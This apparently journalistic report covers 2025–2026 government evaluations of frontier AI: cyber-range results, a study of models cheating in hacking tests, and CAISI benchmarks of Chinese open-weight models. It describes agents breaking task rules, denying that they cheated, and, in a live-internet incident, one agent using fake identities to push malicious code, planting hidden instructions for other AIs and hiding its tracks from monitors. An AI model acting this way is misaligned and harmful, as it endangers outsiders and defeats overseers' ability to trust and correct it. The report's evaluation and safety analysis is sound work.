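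AISI then plots the best models' time horizons against time and fits an exponential curve. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate (2.8 times as long) and to just over an hour and a half at the faster one (5.9 times as long).

AISI treats the shorter doubling time as an acceleration. The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. AISI doesn't state which period the November estimate covered, so a different starting point may account for some of the change. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

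Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend. AISI could no longer measure by how much, because it needed to find the task length at which a model starts to fail, and these models hardly ever failed. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

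AISI keeps the token limit low partly to get around this problem. The limit lowers scores enough for AISI to calculate a time horizon, and it keeps the results comparable with those of older models. However, the horizons understate what the models can do with a realistic token budget.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, with few timings for the six longest. Even accurate times would be an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily do some that people find hard. The calculation excludes the ranges because there were only two in May 2026. The doubling time describes growth in short, separate skills, not in the ability to carry out a whole attack, and it is not a forecast.

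### A target without defenders

In February 2025, Ghanem said that the ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing to check when evaluating cyber risks. The ranges AISI reported on a year later couldn't measure this ability because they had no active defenders, had little of the security software that companies normally use, and didn't penalize models for actions that would have triggered an alert.

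This probably made the attacks look easier than they would have been. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites a March 2026 remark by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* likewise found that models left warning signs when they faced defences. A team watching the network might have stopped some of Mythos Preview's three successful attempts long before the last step.

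AISI also gave the agents access to the network at the start, whereas a real attacker has to get in first and may fail. The designers had built in a route to the end, so there was always one for an agent to find if it kept looking. A real company network may not have one.

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once somebody had directed it to do so and given it access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends that tests go beyond puzzles and passive targets and include active defenders.

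### Zero Energy

AISI spent the following months building harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. It lost some time when agents took unauthorised action against real people during a test comparing an old range with a new one. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) records that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October.

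On 1 December AISI published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route. AISI built it with SpecterOps over five months, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Agents received only a goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). This is much firmer evidence than three successes in ten. A model with a true success rate of 70% would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 70. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

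GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones on average, so its failure in every attempt at the new range suggests that this range is much harder. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in every attempt, so they differ in speed and cost but not in success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

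AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This makes it harder to argue that the models were only following clues the designers had left.

AISI reported that several of the old limits remained. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and no person or AI system responded to alerts. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and the developer's cyber safeguards were off. However, AISI noted that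 the models might have done even better with more computing power, better supporting software or a human guide. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

A week later the institute reported on three new ranges with stronger security than its early ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model released in October with a closed one from June. Neither completed AISI's hardest range, but their similar performance suggests that open models still trailed closed ones by roughly the four to seven months AISI had estimated in July. The best open-weight models have become more capable since then.

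## Cybersecurity: when tested models broke the rules

Most of AISI's short hacking tasks check only whether the agent submits the flag, and an agent can sometimes get it without doing the hacking. It might find a published solution online or extract the answer from the software that runs the test. Its score then rises even though it hasn't shown the skill the evaluators wanted to measure.

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 attempts, and reviewers find that it took a forbidden shortcut in six of the 40. If they count the six as passes, the score is 40%. If they count them as failures, it is 34%, and if they exclude them, it is 34 out of 94, or 36%. Any of these figures could be wrong, because nobody knows whether the agent would have found the proper solution without the shortcut.

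### Cheating in five models

In July 2026, AISI published an analysis of this problem in its own cyber tests. It defined cheating as acting outside a task's scope, or against its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. A model can cheat under this definition without intending to deceive. The definition depends on clear rules, because evaluators ask models to hack in these tests and only the rules determine which hacking is allowed.

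AISI looked for cheating in transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during each attempt. There were far too many for people to read closely, so another language model read them and flagged suspicious actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that staff had found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats the results as minimum figures.

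Each model made 475 attempts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* also gives the rates.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Share of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 43 | 9.1% |
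| Claude Mythos Preview | about 37 | 7.8% |

The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 percentage points, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks a developer's training methods matter more. Five models from two companies are not much evidence for either conclusion.

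These rates count attempts to cheat, many of which fail, so they do not mean the scores were 8 to 14 points too high. For example, an agent that looks for a solution online may find nothing and then solve the task properly.

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, and they may have misunderstood the rules.

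Models' written reasoning didn't reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

The record of the model's actions is therefore the best evidence. When AISI's staff check the transcripts behind its published results, they can concentrate on successful attempts, since a failed shortcut doesn't raise the score. But reading transcripts afterwards does not prevent damage during the test, and an agent can do damage even in an attempt that scores zero.

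### Three days on the live internet

AISI published its analysis on 21 July. Four days later, agents in another AISI test began acting against people who were not involved in the test.

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them.

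Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools to follow. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in a fresh test.

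The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, about three days after the behaviour had started. The agents had used a connection that AISI gave them. They had not escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment that separates them from AISI's other systems, or attacked those systems.

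### Why AISI had left the door open

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with these models. A real attacker can download tools and look things up, so an agent tested without a connection might fail at something it could easily do for an attacker. The filters can also stop an agent before it has shown what it can do. AISI describes both choices as common practice. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

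The fault in the task, however, was unintentional. In some runs, the instructions misled the agent into believing it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. An agent that kept trying would then consider only forbidden routes. But some agents went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed for the proper solution, so the fault explains only some of the violations.

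The instructions also did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models needed such instructions, since developers train them to behave acceptably. The institute had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time.

AISI had already had a warning from an earlier test, described in the July analysis of cheating. It had set up the test wrongly, so nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off an alert and did no damage. AISI then strengthened its systems, which protected the institute from its agents but did not protect other people on the internet.

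Outside experts disagree about how to describe the incident, but not about the need for monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, calls the experiment good science but agrees that purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start. He sees a persistent problem in the models themselves, since agents from several companies have taken routes nobody authorised. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute puts more weight on the people who set up the tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

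AISI promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October AISI reported that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC, and that more work remained. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests. The new monitoring should flag or block forbidden actions as they happen. AISI also promised extra checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route.

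### Replaying the attack

Hobbhahn and Mitchell disagree partly about facts. If Mythos 5 honestly believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, better instructions might have solved the problem. It did call the people it targeted "personas". On 23 October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), which studied this question by replaying the incident with a simulated internet.

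An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated, added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the test.

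With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. This large drop supports AISI's view that its instructions were part of the problem. The explicit ban was still not a reliable safeguard, since three in 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

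When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for answering no. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the person it was attacking could not be a stranger because the test's designers would never require an attack on a stranger, which assumes that the designers had intended the attack. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured continuing the attack.

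Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect. A simpler explanation is that hacking exercises are usually simulated, so a model has some reason to expect another simulation. That could explain a wrong first guess, but not why Mythos 5 continued after answering that a real person would be harmed.

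The researchers also put eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to see how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
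| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model that responded to difficulty in the same way might go ahead. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models may mean that they behave better, or that they are better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models raised it much more often.

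AISI worked closely with Anthropic on the investigation, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day. AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model, so both have an interest in how the incident is described. AISI therefore planned an independent review with METR. In August, AISI and METR were still working out its scope, and by October AISI was giving METR the transcripts and access it needed. No findings appear to have been published by early December 2026.

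Developers had similar incidents in the same period. Anthropic found four in which its models had broken into real systems during cyber tests, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents.

### Old scores and the cost of realistic tests

None of this shows that AISI's published cyber scores are wrong, and its most important claims are among the easiest to check. When Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, reviewers had only three successful attempts to examine, and only one had to be genuine to show that the model could do it. A success rate is easier to get wrong, since a single false success would make the correct rate two in ten, not three in ten.

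AISI is also searching transcripts of past tests, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that went undetected, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The search could find attacks on outsiders without establishing whether every score is valid, because a model can cheat without touching anyone else's systems.

Transcript review also depends on the reviewer not accepting the model's own account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in its own tests because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled them too. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make such checks possible were weakening.

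Safer tests may also be less informative. Until the incident, AISI gave agents open internet access as standard in its cyber tests, so a model tested now with a restricted connection may score lower than an equally capable one did in June. Explicit rules could have the same effect if they make an agent more cautious than an attacker would want. AISI hopes that finer controls will preserve the realism it needs, but evaluators would have to run the same model under both sets of conditions to measure how much the restrictions affect its score. The precautions also delay testing. The highest-risk tests stopped for about two months, long enough for developers to release new models.

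Evaluators can protect outsiders completely by simulating the internet, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, but models may notice. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. This makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret, because it might behave differently when it believes the targets are real. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 also stated that its target was simulated when it attacked a real person.

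## Open-weight models from China: the US government's assessments

AISI depended on Anthropic and OpenAI to switch off the filters on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for its tests. An evaluator of an open-weight model doesn't need the developer's help, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model. The evaluator doesn't have to negotiate a contract and can publish whatever it finds. The developer never sees the test questions and can't change the model during testing.

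Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, NIST's AI center, to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first assessment in September 2025. NIST has since renamed the center, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate that also includes measuring how widely people use foreign systems. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

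### Running a downloaded model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how the center tests such a model. CAISI downloads the parameters from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and runs them on its own cloud servers instead of using the developer's online service. Its findings therefore apply to companies that host the model themselves. Someone using the developer's app might see different refusals, for example.

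Running a model with the wrong settings makes it look worse than it is. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, had recommended. To guard against this, CAISI follows the developer's recommended settings and first checks that it can reproduce a score the developer has published, usually on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

### The first two assessments

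In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested how vulnerable agents were to "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as those using frontier American models. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

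CAISI (2025) next assessed Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot AI and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release in November. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, although it scored 50.5% on the cybersecurity benchmark CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for the DeepSeek model. On Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark, both models scored 40%, far below GPT-5's 73.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by less than one problem on a set of 58 mathematics problems.

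### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains and chose the overall set in advance, so it couldn't pick benchmarks based on their results.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
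| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
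| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI itself built PortBench, a test in which a model must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation supplied the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from a "semi-private" set, which a few third parties may have seen. CAISI describes both tests as uncontaminated, but that claim seems safer for PortBench.

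Nearly all of GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 comes from three of the nine tests. GPT-5.5 was 39 points ahead on the hacking challenges, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. On the other six tests, it was never more than seven points ahead.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's report omitted all three of the tests with large gaps, which helps to explain the difference.

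DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or the model's training data may have included material resembling the public tests. But training on test answers can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI later described as public. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of that benchmark's tasks and estimated the rest of the score. Saturation probably also contributed, since every model in the table scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests.

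### Item response theory

CAISI's comparison over time covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, but DeepSeek V4 took only nine of them. A simple average would favour any model that happened to take easier tests. CAISI therefore uses an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams and RAND applied to biology benchmarks. In the version CAISI uses, the probability that a model solves a task is

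p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. Here are the chances for two invented models.

| Task difficulty | Model with ability 0 | Model with ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (easy) | 73% | 88% |
| 0 (medium) | 50% | 73% |
| 2 (hard) | 12% | 27% |

A computer estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the actual passes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that solves difficult tasks gets a high ability estimate. Once enough models have tried a task, a new model's result on it can be compared with theirs even if they share few other tests.

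CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4, so its odds should be about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. If DeepSeek V4 had a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 would have a 99% chance, so easy tests show little difference between the two.

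The method gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than DeepSeek V4, so it should have about three times the odds of success on any task. But DeepSeek V4 did better on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. A single score can't show that DeepSeek V4 is better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics and worse at hacking. The formula also doesn't account for lucky guesses, which are possible on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA-Diamond.

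The weighting therefore affects the result a lot. CAISI gives the five domains equal weight and splits each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. If only the nine benchmarks in the table counted, the three with large gaps would get half the total weight. Weighting all nine equally would give them a third, and would probably make DeepSeek V4 look somewhat closer to the frontier.

### From an ability score to months

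One way to estimate how far a Chinese model lags is to find an older American model with about the same score and count the months between the two releases. CAISI also plots scores against release dates and, for each country, draws a straight line through the models that scored higher than every earlier model from that country. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, these lines start at the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, which CAISI put at roughly eight months in May 2026.

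The scores also give a rough idea of how fast American models were improving. If DeepSeek V4 was level with GPT-5, American models gained about 460 points in the eight months or so between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 is 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress at that rate. The real uncertainty is larger, because that margin doesn't account for how the benchmarks were chosen or weighted.

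A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. If American models had gained only 30 points a month, the same 460-point gap would have been a lag of about 15 months. The lag can therefore shrink when American progress speeds up, even if the capability gap stays the same.

### The price of a solved task

In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. To evaluate the cost of DeepSeek V4, CAISI looked for an American model that was not much worse on public benchmarks and not much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. This time DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the American one on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

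The comparison includes only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failed attempts. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new text that the model reads, but only about a fifth as much for text it has already processed, and somewhat less for text it writes. Agents reread their earlier work at every step, so DeepSeek's pricing tends to be an advantage on long tasks.

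AISI compared DeepSeek V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, which had done about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks. On the tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28, about 45 times less. CAISI's selection rule excludes expensive models like Opus 4.5. CAISI's comparison suits a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate American model, while AISI's suits someone considering switching from an expensive one.

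### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI (2026). It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

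GLM-5.2's security results were better than DeepSeek's had been. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but when a program tailored attacks to the model, they succeeded sooner than they did against closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated bad purpose. CAISI adds that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these tests measure only how easy it is to misuse the model by prompting.

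For these safeguard tests, CAISI left the American models' external filters on and added none to the Chinese models. Customers would encounter the models this way, but because only the American models had filters, the results are weak evidence about which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

Kimi K3 was harder to test because Moonshot AI released it as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. They could run only selected cybersecurity tests, a limit they attribute to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Evaluators don't fully have the usual advantages of an open-weight model until its parameters are published.

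The main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most capable models gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. Zero in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% on similar tasks. In AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

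CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models. In CAISI's assessment earlier that month, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the same benchmark. The joint assessment gives a different score for GLM-5.2 without explaining the change. The difference is small but amounts to about a third of Kimi K3's lead.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

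### Why estimates of the lag differ

Other organisations have measured the same gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models using an index of cybersecurity ability from the research group Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a shorter estimate from a report by Mozilla. The two governments' estimates for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 show how much the measured gap can vary even for a single model.

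| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
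| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation comes from what the evaluators tested. Open-weight models seem to fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones. On the short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed on par with Opus 4.6, and CAISI found the same using different benchmarks. That agreement makes the four-month figure more credible for this kind of skill. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026.

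CAISI's estimates that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the frontier and GLM-5.2 six months behind aren't fully comparable either. The GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't include ARC-AGI-2, a test on which DeepSeek V4 did badly and which had made the gap look larger. GLM-5.2 may still be closer to the frontier than DeepSeek V4 was.

AISI pairs each open-weight model with a closed one that did about as well and counts the months between their releases, rather than drawing a trend line. This method is easy to follow, but new frontier models come out at irregular intervals, so choosing a neighbouring model can change the answer by a month or more. A trend line smooths out the intervals, but it can be misleading after a sudden jump such as Claude Mythos Preview, because the best model is then well above the line.

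Evaluators also have to decide which date to measure the gap from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of 23 October, describe the best open-weight model as level with the top closed models of "6-7 months ago". If Epoch AI counted back from October, the gap was about two months shorter when GLM-5.3 came out in August. The release date can also be ambiguous. AISI matched Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. Moonshot released its model in October but published the parameters only in November, so the lag was about four months for users of the online service and five for anyone who wanted to run the model privately.

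CAISI and AISI also set different computing budgets. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens for each hacking challenge. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it processes, including rereading, adds another 0.02. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens, read 400,000 new ones and processed 30 million in all would have used 892,000 weighted tokens. CAISI's limit is therefore more generous than it looks beside AISI's 2.5 million tokens for a short task, and results under the two limits are hard to compare. AISI also made no special effort to tune the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

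### Objections to the assessments

Outsiders can't check CAISI's private tests. In May it promised a detailed description of PortBench, and in July it still listed the test as non-public. Readers can't tell whether the tasks suit the programming languages or working style of American models. CAISI has a good reason to keep the tasks secret, because its dispute with DeepSeek is partly about whether public scores can be trusted. An independent group could review the tasks if it agreed to keep them secret. Anyone can already repeat the public tests, including the hacking challenges, where the gap was largest.

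Measuring political content is harder to defend as a test of capability. The 2025 DeepSeek assessment counted how often models repeated "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with an average of about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

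The difference between languages is useful to know because a company that tested the model only in English would miss it. But the US government decided which of a rival's claims count as propaganda, then scored the rival's models on them. A matching set of American government talking points would help show whether models generally favour the views of their home country. CAISI ran the test because its mandate includes foreign influence. The assessments of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 report no propaganda score.

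Officials have also presented the results as a contest. In the 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has a reason to judge Chinese models unfavorably, since its areas of focus include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026).

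The later assessments are more restrained than Lutnick was. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper than its American counterpart and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and neither finding helps promote American AI. Its estimates for hacking also agree fairly well with those of AISI, which has no mandate to promote American companies. Any bias is probably in the choice of what to measure and which models to compare, since false scores on public tests would be easy to expose.

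### NIST's tests on blind data

In July 2026, NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI, announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary program open to developers everywhere. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute data and tasks, and in return NIST tests leading models on them and reports how the models compare. Developers can also submit models, which NIST scores on previously unseen data.

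Outside researchers supply some of the data, so NIST isn't the only body that knows what is in the tests, while only CAISI knows what is in PortBench. But a voluntary programme may attract mainly developers who expect to do well, whereas CAISI can test any open-weight model without its developer's agreement.

AITE is also much narrower so far. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists its first three tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, beginning with a small number of outside models. The agency warns that early results may not predict how a model performs in other uses, and that publishing a score doesn't mean the government endorses the product.

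## Health: tests by clinicians and academics

Health is an obvious subject for outsiders who test the public versions of closed models. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Two studies published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 examined whether chatbots give good advice on where and how urgently to seek care. In one, researchers gave chatbots to members of the public, and in the other, doctors wrote the cases and marked a chatbot's answers.

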